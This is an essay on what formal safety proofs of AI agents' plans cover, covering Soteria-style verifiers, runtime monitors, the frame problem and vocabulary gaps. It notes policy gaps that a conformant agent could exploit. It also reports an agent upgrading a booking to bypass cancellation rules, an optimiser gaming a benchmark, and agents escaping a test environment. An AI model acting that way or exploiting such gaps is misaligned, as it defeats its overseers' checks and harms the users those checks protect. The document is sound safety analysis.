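# What a safety proof about an AI agent's plan does not cover

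## What a plan-level safety proof establishes

An AI agent is a language model connected to tools. A tool is a function that a surrounding program runs for the model, such as listing the files in a folder or sending an email. The model writes the tool's name and arguments, and the program makes the call and adds the result to the model's input, where it shapes the next call. Such agents now do customer service, software engineering and business administration, and many of their calls are difficult or impossible to reverse.

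One safeguard is to have the agent write down a plan before it acts, and then to prove mathematically that the plan obeys a set of rules. The method comes from program verification, a branch of computer science that dates to the 1960s. A proof can cover every case, whereas a test covers only one, so the result is strong as long as it isn't taken to show more than was proved.

A *plan* is the branching sequence of tool calls that an agent commits to before it acts. It needs branches because some choices depend on results the agent doesn't have yet. For example, whether to delete a file may depend on a date that the agent can get only by listing the files. A *tool contract* is a declaration of the conditions for calling a tool and the results and effects of calling it. Somebody writes the contract, often with a language model's help, and nothing forces the tool's code to match it. The effects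 are chosen from an *effect vocabulary*, a fixed list of the kinds of change that the verifier can represent.

The *policy* is the set of formal rules that the plan must obey, and the *verifier* is the program that checks whether it does. The verifier works on a formal model, a mathematical description of the tools and their surroundings that it builds from the contracts, and never accesses the files or the mail server themselves. From here on, "the model" means this description, and "the language model" means the system that writes the plans. The model also includes a *frame assumption*, which is that anything a contract does not list as changed stays the same.

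### The drafts folder

In a made-up example, a user asks an agent to clear old drafts out of a shared folder, `/drafts`, and email the team a summary of them. The folder holds 40 files. Nine belong to colleagues, and 12 of the user's own are more than 90 days old. The agent has four tools.

| Tool | Condition for calling | Declared result | Declared effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| `list(folder)` | the folder exists | path, owner and age of each file in it | Read(folder) |
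| `read(path)` | the file exists | the file's text | Read(path) |
| `delete(path)` | the file exists | a confirmation | Delete(path) |
| `send(recipient, text)` | the address is well formed | a confirmation | Send(recipient) |

The effect vocabulary is Read(path), Write(path), Delete(path) and Send(recipient). None of the four tools declares a Write, so in the model this agent cannot write to any file at all. The policy has a deletion rule and a mail rule:

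- For every Delete(p), the file p lies in `/drafts` and the user owns it.
- There is at most one Send, and its recipient is the team's address.

The agent submits this plan:

```
files = list("/drafts")
for each f in files:
    if f.owner == user and f.age > 90 days:
        text = read(f.path)
        delete(f.path)
send(team, summary of the texts)
```

The loop is shorthand for a sequence of calls with branches, because a listing is finite. The proof then takes four steps.

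1. After `list`, its contract gives the verifier two facts: every entry lies in `/drafts`, and every entry carries its real owner. The only effect so far is a Read, and the policy has no rule about reading.
2. The plan reaches `delete` only in the branch where `f.owner == user`. Together with the facts from the listing, this gives a file in `/drafts` that the user owns, which is what the deletion rule demands. The contract of `delete` lists one effect, so there is nothing else to check.
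3. For the next file, the listing has to be still true. The contract of `delete` does not mention other files, so by the frame assumption their owners and locations have not changed. The same argument therefore works for the next file, and for every file after it.
4. No call inside the loop declares a Send. The single `send` comes afterwards, goes to the team, and ends the plan, so the mail rule holds.

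Without the owner test, the plan's proof fails at the deletion. The contract of `list` allows it to return a listing that contains a colleague's old file, and the verifier can produce that listing as a counterexample.

What the verifier has established, if π is the plan, φ the policy and M the model, is

$$\forall e \in \mathrm{Exec}_M(\pi): \; e \models \varphi$$

The theorem means that every execution of the plan that the model M admits obeys the policy. The proof doesn't depend on the 40 files, the nine or the 12, so it holds for any number of files and any mixture of owners, which no amount of testing could show. But it covers only executions in M. If the real `list` reports the wrong owner for a colleague's file, the plan may delete that file even though the theorem is still true.

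*Guardians of the Agents* (Erik Meijer, 2025) shows why verifiers need something like the frame assumption in the third step. Its deletion tool accepts a pattern, so `*.txt` deletes every text file. A language model asked for a plan that deletes `foo.txt` and `bar.txt` may well choose `*.txt`, because one call is shorter than two. If the contract for the task requires only that those two files be gone afterwards, the plan passes. Something has to require that all the other files are still there.

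Meijer adds that clause to the tool's contract and reports that the `*.txt` plan then fails to verify. Strictly, the contract for the whole task needs the clause too, because a plan that deletes other files still satisfies "these two files are gone", however carefully one describes the tool. He traces the difficulty to John McCarthy and Patrick Hayes, who named it the frame problem in 1969. One can write such a clause by hand for each tool, but nobody can list everything a deletion leaves unchanged, whereas a general rule covers it all in one line. The drawback is that leaving something out of a contract now counts as asserting that it did not change.

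### Soteria

*SOTERIA* (He, Desai and colleagues, 2026) describes what is probably the most developed system of this kind so far. For each new domain, a language model drafts contracts and policy formulas from the written policy and the tools' documentation. People then go through the policy clause by clause, check that each rule about state-changing actions has at least one formula, and write any missing formulas by hand. This check covers only rules that can be enforced from the record of tool calls. The process took the team a few hours for each of three benchmarks and produced 24, 33 and 41 formulas.

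Soteria's contracts are simpler than those in the drafts example. Each has a condition on a tool's inputs and a condition on its returned result, but no separate list of effects. The policy formulas refer to the record of calls. In practice, the policies use tool names to describe effects, so "cancellation" means whatever happens when the agent calls the cancel tool.

The planner, again a language model, writes its plan in a small programming language. The plan amounts to a *guarded transition system*, a directed graph whose nodes are stages of the job and whose edges are the steps between them. Each edge carries at most one action, usually a tool call. It also has a guard, a true-or-false condition on the data collected so far. The step may go ahead only if the guard is true. In the drafts example, the owner-and-age test would be a guard.

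The verifier runs before any of the data exist, so Soteria computes a *symbolic state* Σ(s) for each node s. This is a formula that describes every combination of values that the plan's variables could have when execution reaches s. Soteria starts at the first node and follows the edges. At each edge, it adds the guard to the formula and, if the edge has a tool call, the result condition from that tool's contract. Where paths meet, it joins their formulas with "or". Soteria uses the symbolic states for three checks.

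- Contracts: every call must meet the tool's precondition. For tool *a* with arguments *v* behind guard *g*, the verifier has to prove Σ(s) ∧ g ⇒ Pₐ(v).
- Progress: the plan must not get stuck. Each Σ(s) has to be satisfiable, or else the node is dead code, and at each branching point Σ(s) has to imply that at least one guard is true.
- Policy: every path to an end point must satisfy every formula. For this the verifier keeps imaginary books alongside the plan: a step counter, a log of calls for each relevant tool, and a map of which results fed into which variables. "A before B" then becomes a comparison of two step numbers.

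He and colleagues illustrate the policy check with an airline that forbids cancelling a booking once the passenger has flown part of it. A plan looks up the booking, computes its age, and cancels if the age is 24 hours or less. No path calls the flown-status tool. At the end point, the cancellation log has an entry but the flown-status log is empty, so the formula fails. The planner then gets the plan back with a note identifying the broken rule.

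Dafny, an automatic program verifier, does the proofs, with a limit of ten seconds per node. The planner can retry up to eight times. On the airline benchmark with the language model GPT-5.4-mini, 65 of 68 planning rounds ended in a verified plan when the planner had pre-verified fragments for standard procedures, compared with 38 of 60 without them. When no attempt passes every check, Soteria uses the best partly verified plan it has, so some plans run without a full proof.

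There is a second gap, and it matters more. In its normal mode Soteria shows the plan to the language model that carries out the task as a shrinking checklist, and that language model remains free to call something else. Hence the runtime monitor. Before each call the monitor tests the precondition and works out whether adding the call to the record would break a formula; if so, it blocks the call. After the call it compares the returned result with the contract and aborts the run if they disagree, because a false contract undermines whatever the verifier proved from it. A cancel call that returns a booking still marked as active would trigger this. A tool that returns the right answer and does something extra on the side would not, since the monitor examines only what comes back. (Soteria also has a strict mode, in which only fully verified plans run and only the steps that the plan allows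 can go ahead. There the proof itself carries the guarantee.)

### What the 100% measures

He and colleagues tested Soteria on 207 tasks from three benchmarks: 50 airline and 114 retail customer-service tasks from τ²-bench, and 43 file, terminal and document tasks from Toolathlon. Using four language models, from GPT-5.4-mini to Claude Opus 4.6, they compared Soteria with an unguarded agent and three existing guardrail systems. Soteria's conformance, the share of tasks without a single violation of the formulas, was 100% in every setting, while no baseline exceeded 93%. Its average task success was 1.7 times that of the best baselines.

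The monitor enforces the same formulas that define conformance. For most of them, the 100% conformance therefore follows from the design, because the monitor stops any call that would count as a violation. The result is a good test of whether the monitor works. It is also informative about rules that blocking cannot enforce, such as the Toolathlon rule that an agent must read a file back after writing it. It is not independent evidence that the agents obeyed the written policies, let alone that nothing bad happened. He and colleagues also mention that they corrected some formulas and added missing ones while auditing the results.

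Calls that satisfy a formal policy can still violate the written policy it is meant to represent. *LEANGUARD* (Sankar, Ganguly and colleagues, 2026) tested its own guardrail against both on τ²-bench. The guardrail let through no call that its formal policy forbids, but a language model that judged the same episodes against the written policy still flagged 5.6% of them, down from 9.7% without the guardrail. The judge also makes mistakes, so 5.6% is a rough estimate, though the rate isn't zero.

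Reading Soteria's formulas also reveals gaps. The rule for deleting files on Toolathlon requires the agent to have listed a directory first, but it can be any directory. Another rule protects common data formats such as `.docx` and `.csv`. The email rules require a subject, a body and an @ in the address. An agent that lists one folder, deletes a colleague's `.txt` drafts from another and emails a stranger about it is scored as fully conformant. The airline formulas have a less obvious gap. In one unguarded run, the agent upgraded a booking to business class so that it would qualify for cancellation, which the airline's policy does not permit. The printed eligibility formula requires an earlier lookup showing business class, so an agent that upgraded the booking and then looked it up again would satisfy it.

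The proof alone improved conformance surprisingly little. On the airline tasks with the monitor off, static verification raised conformance from 74% to 80% for GPT-5.4-mini and from 54% to 56% for Gemini 3 Flash. Pre-verified fragments did not change GPT-5.4-mini's figure and brought Gemini 3 Flash's to 58%. Nearly all of GPT-5.4-mini's planning rounds with fragments ended in a verified plan, so the most likely explanation is that the agent departed from the plan, and the proof covers only an agent that follows it.

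The success figures also need careful reading, because a task that an agent completed while breaking a formula does not count as a success. The table compares averages over the four language models, calculated from He and colleagues' published results, with the best baseline chosen separately for each model.

| Benchmark | Soteria | Best baseline, violations excluded | Best baseline, all completed tasks |
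|---|---|---|---|
| Airline | 70.0% | 43.0% | 61.0% |
| Retail | 56.8% | 34.2% | 40.6% |
| Toolathlon | 14.0% | 5.2% | 19.8% |

If we count all completed tasks, the factor of 1.7 falls to about 1.2, and the baselines do better than Soteria on Toolathlon. The gains on the customer-service tasks look real, especially for Claude Opus 4.6, which completed 90.4% of the retail tasks with Soteria and at most 53.5% without it. The gains are less certain for smaller language models. When He and colleagues ran the airline tests five times with GPT-5.4-mini and up to three retries, Soteria averaged 50.8% and AgentSpec, an existing guardrail, averaged 48.0%, with overlapping confidence intervals.

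### Other designs

Meijer's article proposes that the agent submit a complete workflow in a restricted format, and that nothing run until a checker has accepted it. His main target is prompt injection, where text in an email or a web page hijacks the agent. If the agent commits to its calls before it opens the mailbox, a malicious email can't add a call. If the agent has already been tricked into writing a workflow that would send mailbox contents to an outside address, a data-flow rule catches that before execution. Meijer concedes that nobody had formally measured how planning ahead affects an agent's usefulness, though Soteria's later results provide some evidence.

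The article also proposes that the agent supply a formal proof that its planned actions are safe. In a 2026 talk, Meijer returns to this idea, shows what a program with such a proof could look like, and credits the principle to the proof-carrying code of the 1990s. AI Engineer's *Make the Agent Produce a Program Before It Can Act* (2026), the write-up of the talk, includes a small version in Lean, a language for machine-checked proofs. The plan language has three constructions: finish, read a file, and remove a file. The property "no deletion" has proof rules for finishing and reading but none for removing, so no plan that removes a file can obtain a proof. If a plan reads a file, the proof must cover every text the file could contain. According to the write-up, the proof excludes one construction and does not protect against an interpreter that secretly deletes files while it handles a read.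 normalform-ai's *Guardians Synergies* identifies metareflection/guardians as the open-source implementation of Meijer's proposal.

Other systems check each call as it comes up, rather than a plan. In *LeanGuard*, Sankar and colleagues prove once, when they build the policy, that the decision procedure matches the policy's formal meaning. After that, each call needs only a quick evaluation. Their guarantee holds only if the facts given to the checker reflect the real state of the system and every consequential call passes through the checker. In *NOMOS*, Choi (2026) compiles written policies into a similar checker, which takes its facts only from tool results and user messages, never from the language model's claims. In *Provably Secure Agent Guardrail* (2026), a logic solver tests each proposed action against fixed security axioms. *ETAS* (2026) builds the checks into a programming language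 for agents. Its guarantees also depend on complete mediation, which means that the agent can affect the world only through the checked interface.

Checking call by call has an advantage in the drafts example. The checker can look up a file's owner just before the deletion, so it doesn't need the frame assumption to conclude that the owner hasn't changed since the listing. It still depends on the declared effect of `delete`. It also can't establish in advance that a required later step will happen, or that the job won't get stuck after half the files are deleted.

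The field is small. Dantas, Nowroozi and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Safe LLM Agents*, reviewed 38 studies on specifying, verifying and enforcing safety rules for agents built on language models. They class 15 as working before execution and eight as working at runtime. According to their classification table, however, five of the 15 translate ordinary language into formulas and three verify programs rather than agents' plans, which leaves about seven. They report that existing verified systems handle plans of five to 30 actions. Their search ran in May 2026, and when they repeated it in September they found ten eligible papers that it had missed, so the counts are approximate. They also give seven of their nine main findings the lowest grade of certainty, because each rests on one or two studies in narrow domains.

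In a study on the original τ-bench, a guardrail blocked up to 94% of unsafe actions, but in most settings agents completed fewer than 5% of tasks both safely and correctly because they found other unsafe routes. Soteria addresses this by keeping a verified route ready for when the monitor blocks a call.

Dantas and colleagues put the most stress on an earlier bottleneck, writing the formulas. On a benchmark that asks for formal descriptions of planning problems, GPT-4o produced valid syntax 96.1% of the time and the right meaning 24.8% of the time; the best fine-tuned system reached 34.2%. GPT-4o dates from 2024 and is a poor guide to what current language models would score. But however well a model scores, if a formula is well formed and wrong, the verifier will prove that the plan obeys the wrong formula, and its output will look the same as if the formula were right.

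## Why a proof is silent about effects outside its vocabulary

A plan can pass the verifier and still do harm by causing a kind of change that the effect vocabulary has no term for. This can happen even if every formula means what its author intended and every contract lists all of its tool's effects that the vocabulary can express. A better verifier would not help, and the proof of this is only a few lines long.

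### The argument

In the drafts example, a colleague might keep a synchronised copy of `/drafts` on her laptop, where a program deletes her copy of any file that disappears from the server. When the agent deletes the user's 12 old drafts, the program would also delete her 12 copies, including one she needs for a meeting the next day. The paths in the effect vocabulary name only files on the server, so Delete(path) cannot refer to a file on her laptop.

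A world is everything that happens while the plan runs, whether or not anybody observes it. In one world, $w_{\text{sync}}$, the colleague has her copy. In another, $w_{\text{plain}}$, nobody synchronises the folder, and the rest is the same. Both worlds have the same 40 files with the same owners and ages. In both, the agent makes the same calls, gets the same results and causes the same 26 effects that the vocabulary can express: 13 Reads, 12 Deletes and one Send.

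Let W be the set of worlds and S the set of states that the model can represent. A state includes the record of calls and effects so far, because the mail rule depends on the number of Sends. The *projection* p: W → S maps each world to the state that describes it and drops whatever the vocabulary cannot express.

1. The verifier works only with model states. Whether a world w obeys a policy φ therefore depends only on p(w), and one can write the answer as φ(p(w)).
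2. The two worlds differ only in something that the vocabulary omits, so $p(w_{\text{plain}}) = p(w_{\text{sync}})$.
3. Hence $\varphi(p(w_{\text{plain}})) = \varphi(p(w_{\text{sync}}))$. Either both worlds obey the policy or neither does, although only $w_{\text{sync}}$ contains the harm.

The conclusion relies only on the fact that a function gives equal outputs for equal inputs, so it holds for every policy written in this vocabulary. Both worlds in the example satisfy the policy, because in each the agent deleted 12 user-owned files in `/drafts` and sent one email to the team. The theorem covers $w_{\text{sync}}$, and its conclusion is true there even though the colleague has lost her files.

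Premise 1 follows from how verifiers work. Soteria's verifier has only the plan, the policy and the contracts, which are identical in both worlds. A runtime monitor also receives the results of the calls, but those results (the listing and the 12 confirmations) are identical too. Premise 2 is more open to challenge because it is a claim about a particular vocabulary and a particular harm.

A policy can protect the laptop without any term for laptops, for example by banning all deletions. But that ban would also stop the user from clearing out the folder when nobody synchronises it. No policy in this vocabulary can allow the deletions in $w_{\text{plain}}$ and forbid them in $w_{\text{sync}}$. The argument also doesn't show that the harm is likely. That depends on how many people synchronise the folder, which is not part of the verifier's input.

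### Silence and false assertion

The model implies nothing about the laptop. Neither "her copies are gone" nor "her copies are still there" can be translated into the vocabulary, so neither can follow from the contracts. The model contains nothing false, and $p(w_{\text{sync}})$ is one of the executions in $\mathrm{Exec}_M(\pi)$ that the theorem covers.

An undeclared effect is a different fault. Suppose that one of the nine files belonging to colleagues holds a colleague's comments on an old draft, and that `delete` removes this file along with the draft. The vocabulary can express this as a second Delete, but the contract of `delete` lists only the deletion of the file that the agent names. Under the frame assumption, the model therefore implies that the comments still exist, although they have been deleted. The verifier certified that the plan obeys the deletion rule, but the agent has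 broken the rule by deleting a file that the user does not own. The theorem doesn't cover this run because the run isn't possible in the model.

The formal rule that "nothing else changes" applies only to things the vocabulary can express, although in ordinary English it sounds like a claim about the whole world. Leaving an effect out of a contract therefore amounts to denying it only if the vocabulary can express that effect. Otherwise, the omission has no consequence in the model.

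The faults also differ in who can discover them. A second listing of `/drafts` would show that the comments have gone, which contradicts the model. In *Progression and Regression Using Sensors*, De Giacomo and Levesque describe a security robot that closes a door and later finds it open. If the door stays shut whenever the robot is alone, the robot can infer that somebody else is in the building. Further listings would not reveal the loss on the laptop, because somebody has to look there or already know about the synchronisation.

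### Where the frame assumption comes from

McCarthy and Hayes (1969), in *Some Philosophical Problems from the Standpoint of Artificial Intelligence*, wanted a program that decides what to do by proving that a strategy will reach its goal. One of their test cases was a person who looks up a telephone number and dials it. They could not prove that a conversation would follow, because none of their premises implied that the person still had a telephone after consulting the phone book. They added a premise that the person did, but noted that with n actions and m facts that can change, one might need mn statements about what stays the same. For the four tools in the drafts example, and the owner, location and text of 40 files, that makes 480 statements.

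This is the frame problem, which Meijer ran into again with his `*.txt` deletion. The first remedy McCarthy and Hayes suggest, "all others being presumed unchanged", is the frame assumption.

Reiter (1991), in *The Frame Problem in the Situation Calculus*, gave the rule a form that many later systems use. His subtitle offers "a simple solution (sometimes)". For each changeable fact, one writes a single condition that settles when the fact holds after an action. In the drafts example, where no tool creates files, the condition for the existence of a file f is:

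$$\mathrm{Exists}(f) \text{ after } a \iff \mathrm{Exists}(f) \text{ before } a \;\wedge\; a \neq \mathtt{delete}(f)$$

The formula, read from left to right, gives the declared effect of `delete`. The right-to-left direction is the frame assumption that a file that existed before still exists unless the agent called `delete` on it. The colleague's comments falsify this assumption.

De Giacomo and Levesque call this a "strong completeness assumption", since a fact may change only in the ways that somebody has listed. In their example, a robot works in a building with other occupants, where doors open and close unpredictably, so it can't tell from its own actions whether a door is open. Brachman and Levesque's lecture slides, *KR & R* (2005), list the same restriction among the limits of the standard formalism, which has no unnamed events and no hidden outside actions, such as the one performed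 by the program on the colleague's laptop.

The *ramification problem* concerns indirect effects. The agent's call removes a file from the server, and a separate mechanism then removes the synchronised copy. A modeller who knows the mechanism can add a law, such as "a synchronised copy exists only as long as the original does", and derive the loss of the copy from the declared deletion. Contracts then don't have to list every consequence, but the modeller must still think of synchronised copies and include a term for them. Reiter's solution allows for indirect effects only if somebody has supplied them.

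The *qualification problem* is the difficulty of listing every condition an action needs in order to work. McCarthy's example in *Circumscription* is crossing a river in a rowboat, which requires oars and rowlocks that are present, unbroken and compatible. However long the list grows, somebody can think of another requirement. In the drafts example, `delete` has one condition, that the file exists. A real deletion also needs a running server, an account with permission and an unlocked file. A proof that the plan will finish depends on all of these, but a proof that it never deletes the wrong file does not.

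McCarthy's remedy is to conclude that the only obstacles are those one can derive from the known facts. He describes such conclusions as conjectures that one has included all the relevant facts. In a puzzle about getting six people across a river, nobody may answer that there's a bridge half a mile upstream, because the conventions of puzzles exclude whatever the text doesn't mention. On a real riverbank, the absence of a bridge is a hypothesis. A new fact, such as the bridge, can overturn one of these conjectures, whereas an ordinary deduction remains valid no matter what premises are added.

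A verifier makes ordinary deductions from the contracts. Before it runs, somebody assumes that the contracts are complete, which is a conjecture. If that person later learns that `delete` affects comments in a way its contract omits, the proof is still valid, but the plan needs a new proof from a new contract, and such a proof may not exist.

### The model and the world

Smith (1985) applied the same point to nuclear weapons in *The Limits of Correctness*. On 5 October 1960, the American early-warning station at Thule, Greenland, reported a large Soviet missile attack. The moon had risen and was reflecting the station's radar signals. The officers assessing the threat did not believe the report, partly because Khrushchev was in New York.

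Nobody had proved the warning system correct, but Smith argues that a proof would not have exposed the fault. Its designers would have written both the specification and the program using a model that left out the moon, and the proof would have shown that the two agreed. He wanted computer scientists to call this "relative consistency" instead of "correctness". He writes that logic has a precise theory of how descriptions relate to models but none of how models relate to the world. Simulations don't fill this gap, because people build them from the same models.

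Smith's explanation is that a model must leave things out to be usable, while the action it describes takes place in the whole world. For example, Delete(path) is an entry in a record, but the call behind it removes a real file and whatever depends on it.

In his refrigerator example, a contract with a supplier might require an internal temperature of 3 to 6 degrees, a maximum of 200 watts and a volume of half a cubic metre. It would probably not prohibit the refrigerator from throwing objects across the kitchen when somebody opens the door. People rely on common sense to rule out such behaviour, but a verifier can check only the written specification.

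In his essay, Smith put the limit of verification at programs of several hundred lines, but teams have since verified far larger systems, including the operating-system kernel seL4. That progress concerns how well a program matches its model, so it doesn't affect his main point. His closing remark that there will always be another moonrise goes further than his argument. Every model omits something, but whether any omission matters depends on the system and on what people want from it.

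*Reality Is the Final Verifier* (Krentsel, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) separates these two dependencies. The paper is about agents that produce software, but a plan can take the place of the program. The *requirement gap* is the difference between what the responsible people want and the requirements they have recorded. The *model gap* is the difference between the environment in which the software will run and the model of that environment. An *evaluation gap* exists when the checker accepts something that violates the recorded requirements within the model. A sound proof closes the evaluation gap but does not change the other two.

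In one of their cases, an optimiser was told to speed up a key-value store, a database that returns whatever value a client has saved under a given name. It raised throughput about sixfold by not storing the values at all. The benchmark's values were predictable, so the program could regenerate them on demand. There was a requirement gap, because the requirements did not include keeping arbitrary values, and a model gap, because real clients do not send predictable values.

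The colleague's laptop falls into both gaps. The policy has no rule against causing colleagues to lose work, although the user doesn't want that to happen, and the model leaves out the synchronised copies that exist in the world. Krentsel and colleagues point out that narrowing one gap need not narrow the other. The two are more closely tied for a plan verifier, because its policy is a formula in the effect vocabulary, so the missing rule can't be added until the vocabulary includes the missing term.

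Their model gap also includes both what the model "omits" and what it "misrepresents". They use this category for the July 2026 break-in at Hugging Face, in which OpenAI's agents escaped from a test environment. The evaluators assumed that the environment was isolated, but it had a route to the internet. Because the assumption was false, the case resembles an undeclared effect more than an unmodelled one, in the terms used here.

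Krentsel and colleagues claim that in an open, changing world, we generally can't certify that either gap is closed. For the requirement gap, they argue that people can't state everything they want and discover some of it only by seeing how a system behaves. For example, someone may realise only after an agent has paid a large refund that such refunds need human approval. A program that learns to predict people's judgements doesn't solve this, because it can match every past judgement and still be wrong about a new case. For the model gap, they argue that reasoning within a model can't establish what the model omits, and that a formal description of the real world would be another model. Testing in the real world helps but can't cover rare disasters or conditions that don't exist yet.

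This argument is supported by illustrative cases but no theorem. The projection can be used to prove one part of it, that reasoning inside a model cannot distinguish two worlds that share a model state. The claim about what people want rests on observation. It is plausible for a policy like "don't harm colleagues' work" and much less plausible for "send at most one email".

### Three ways around the argument

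One remedy is to enlarge the vocabulary. Adding an effect, DeleteCopy(device, path), gives the two worlds different model states, so a rule can forbid the loss of a colleague's copy. This works for any effect that somebody has identified and can describe. The verifier also needs information about which devices synchronise the folder. If no tool reports this, the verifier must assume that some device might be synchronising it, and will reject every plan that deletes a shared file.

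Adding DeleteCopy to the vocabulary also creates a less obvious problem. The frame assumption now applies to the term, so every contract that doesn't mention it implies that the tool deletes no copies. If somebody adds the term but forgets to revise the contract of `delete`, the model wrongly implies that `delete` deletes no copies, whereas before it implied nothing about them. Each new term therefore requires rereading every tool's contract. Krentsel and colleagues point out that adding detail moves the boundary of the model without showing that nothing important lies outside. To escape the argument for all harms at once, a vocabulary would have to give every world its own state, and a model that detailed would be as unmanageable as the world.

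Another response is to give up the frame assumption and treat everything unknown as possibly changed. De Giacomo and Levesque show a moderate version, in which rules about what persists have guards, the conditions under which they apply. For example, a door stays as the robot left it if the robot is alone in the building. When the guard doesn't hold, the robot has to use a sensor, and where it has no sensor, it can conclude nothing. If colleagues may transfer files in `/drafts` at any time, the plan has to look up the owner again before each deletion, as a call-by-call checker can. This extra work is reasonable, although the proof still assumes that nothing happens between the check and the deletion.

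The full version, which assumes that any call might have any effect its contract doesn't exclude, is unusable. Under it, `read` might delete a colleague's file and `list` might send an email, so no plan that calls a tool could satisfy the deletion rule or the mail rule. It still wouldn't cover the laptop, because it includes only effects in the vocabulary. Adding a catch-all effect called Other, for changes of any unnamed kind, doesn't help. A policy that forbids Other would reject every plan that uses a tool, and a policy that permits it would give no more protection than before. McCarthy has the same problem when he adds "something that prevents the use of the boat" to his language, and he gets a usable result only by conjecturing that no such thing exists.

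The most promising response is to choose a vocabulary on which the harm wholly depends. If H is the set of worlds that contain the harm, this means that there is a property h of model states such that:

$$w \in H \iff h(p(w))$$

If the vocabulary has a term h that is true exactly when the harm occurs, two worlds with the same state never differ in the harm, so premise 2 fails. A policy that forbids h then rules out the harm, provided that the model's states describe the world accurately. For example, if the harm is an email from the agent to somebody outside the team, and `send` is the agent's only way of sending one, then Send(recipient) determines whether the harm occurs.

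Krentsel and colleagues make an exception for such cases. Their example is a circuit that adds two 8-bit numbers and must output (x + y) mod 256. The requirement is exact and the model can include all 65,536 pairs of inputs, so one can certify that both gaps are closed. The certificate covers only that property, and timing, power consumption and heat tolerance would each need new requirements and a larger model. Smith likewise expects models to do best in "systematic domains" (a term he takes from Terry Winograd), such as warehouse inventories, where the relevant objects and relations are clear in advance.

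This limits which properties can be proved. The verifier's vocabulary is enough to express "no email leaves the team" but not "no colleague loses work", so people may be tempted to replace the harm they care about with a narrower one that the verifier can express. The equivalence above is also a claim about the world, so the verifier can't prove it and it needs other evidence.

A one-sided version requires only that every world with the harm violates the policy, even if some harmless worlds violate it too. The ban on all deletions meets this requirement if the only harm at issue is the loss of copies through the agent's deletions. Such a policy makes sense when the harm is severe and the agent can do without the forbidden action, but an agent whose job is to delete files can hardly do without deletions.

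### Undecidability and incompleteness

Undecidability and incompleteness theorems concern questions that a formal language can express, so they do not explain why a proof fails to cover effects outside its vocabulary. An undecidability theorem shows that no program can answer every question of a certain kind, such as whether an arbitrary program will eventually stop. An incompleteness theorem shows that a formal system cannot prove some true statements in its own language.

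Hasan (2026) tries to apply such a result to AI policies in *Incompleteness of AI Safety Verification via Kolmogorov Complexity*. He encodes an input, an output and a policy as one bit string, x, and writes P(x) for "the output obeys the policy". The Kolmogorov complexity K(x) is the length of the shortest program that prints x. His theorem is that if a formal system is sound and a program can list its proofs, then for any sufficiently large n the system cannot prove any statement of the form "P(x) and K(x) > n".

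The proof is by contradiction. If the system could prove such statements for arbitrarily large n, a short program could search the system's proofs until it found such a statement for a given n, then print the x in it. The program needs a fixed number of bits plus about log n bits to specify n. For large n that is fewer than n bits, so x would have a description shorter than n bits, which contradicts the statement.

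Hasan concludes that no fixed verifier can certify all compliant cases above any given level of complexity, but this doesn't follow from the theorem. The obstacle is proving K(x) > n, which is hard whatever the policy. The theorem leaves open whether the system can prove P(x) alone, and for many policies it can. If the policy is that the output begins with a zero, a checker only has to read one bit, however complex the rest of the string is. Similarly, a checker can go through a finished record of calls line by line to test it against the deletion rule, even if all the file names are random.

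A stronger proof system, more computing time or a simpler plan language can help when a proof is hard, but not when the vocabulary leaves something out. The drafts plan is finite, and the verifier can settle every question about it that the vocabulary can express, but none of those questions is about the laptop. Only information from outside the model would help answer a question about the laptop.

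The two limits also cause opposite errors. When a sound verifier reaches the limit of what it can prove, it fails to certify a plan that may be safe, as happens in Soteria when the prover exceeds its ten-second limit. A gap in the vocabulary can instead lead the verifier to certify a plan that does harm.

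## How the choice of modelled effects limits what a verifier can catch

One can calculate a ceiling on what a verifier will catch before anybody runs it. Suppose the people responsible for an agent list every hazard they can think of, meaning every way the agent could cause harm. Call the list K. Let E be the hazards in K that the effect vocabulary can express, and F the hazards in E that some clause of the policy forbids. Even a perfect verifier, which never makes a mistake or runs out of time, rejects a plan only when some execution in the model violates a clause. It therefore catches only hazards in F, and:

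$$\frac{|\text{caught}|}{|K|} \;\le\; \frac{|F|}{|K|} \;=\; \frac{|E|}{|K|}\cdot\frac{|F|}{|E|}$$

With invented numbers, suppose the list has 40 hazards, the vocabulary can express 28 of them, and clauses forbid 21. The ceiling is then 0.70 × 0.75 = 0.525, or 52.5%. The real figure may be lower, because a contract that omits an effect can hide a forbidden hazard from the verifier. Seven of the missing hazards need only a new clause, which would raise the ceiling to 70%. The other 12 need new terms in the vocabulary, so more work on the policy alone won't help with them. (The bound leaves out blanket bans, such as the ban on all deletions that would protect the synchronised laptop.)

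The 40 hazards are only the ones somebody thought of. If there are 20 more that nobody listed and no clause stops, the ceiling falls to 21 out of 60, or 35%. Some clauses do stop unlisted hazards. The deletion rule, for example, protects a colleague's file whatever led the agent to try to delete it. So 52.5% is the ceiling for the listed hazards, not an estimate of the share of all hazards that the clauses could stop. It also gives a lost draft and a leaked salary letter equal weight. And it can rise with no gain in safety, because it depends on how people divide up the hazards. Splitting one forbidden hazard into five raises the ceiling to 25 out of 44, or 56.8%.

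### Coarse and fine effects

The Model Context Protocol (MCP), a widely used standard for connecting agents to tools, has a very coarse vocabulary for effects. A tool's provider may attach four yes-or-no hints: whether the tool only reads, whether it is destructive, whether it is *idempotent* (repeating a call has no further effect), and whether it deals with outside systems. A tool that deletes one file looks the same as a tool that wipes the server. These hints can't express the deletion rule from the drafts example, because none of them records a path or an owner. *What a Random Draw from the MCP Registry Contains* (2026) reports that 58.8% of 2,766 sampled tools had no hints at all.

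*When Tool Calls Succeed but Workflows Fail* (Trofimov and Novikov, 2026) lists eight ways in which a series of calls can leave the world in a bad state, and works out what an interface would have to reveal to exclude each one. The four hints don't fully express any of these requirements. For example, if `send` times out after the email has gone out and the surrounding program tries again, the team gets two emails. To prevent this, the mail server needs an identifier that marks the second attempt as a repeat of the first, which the idempotence hint doesn't supply. The drafts vocabulary has a similar gap, because it can count Sends but has no term for a call whose outcome the agent doesn't know.

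Rating effects on a single scale from harmless to dangerous wouldn't be enough either. Trofimov and Novikov point out that adding one to a counter is safe in any order but not safe to repeat, whereas a deletion is safe to repeat but its order matters.

Some evidence suggests that describing effects in more detail helps agents. *Callability Is Not Operability* (2026) compared agents using interfaces with and without detailed descriptions of effects. After a lost response, the detailed interfaces cut duplicate effects by 57 percentage points. When the state or the agent's authority had changed since planning, they cut unsafe actions by 50 percentage points (95% confidence interval 31 to 68). The benefit varied between agents, and the experiment measured their behaviour, not what a verifier could prove.

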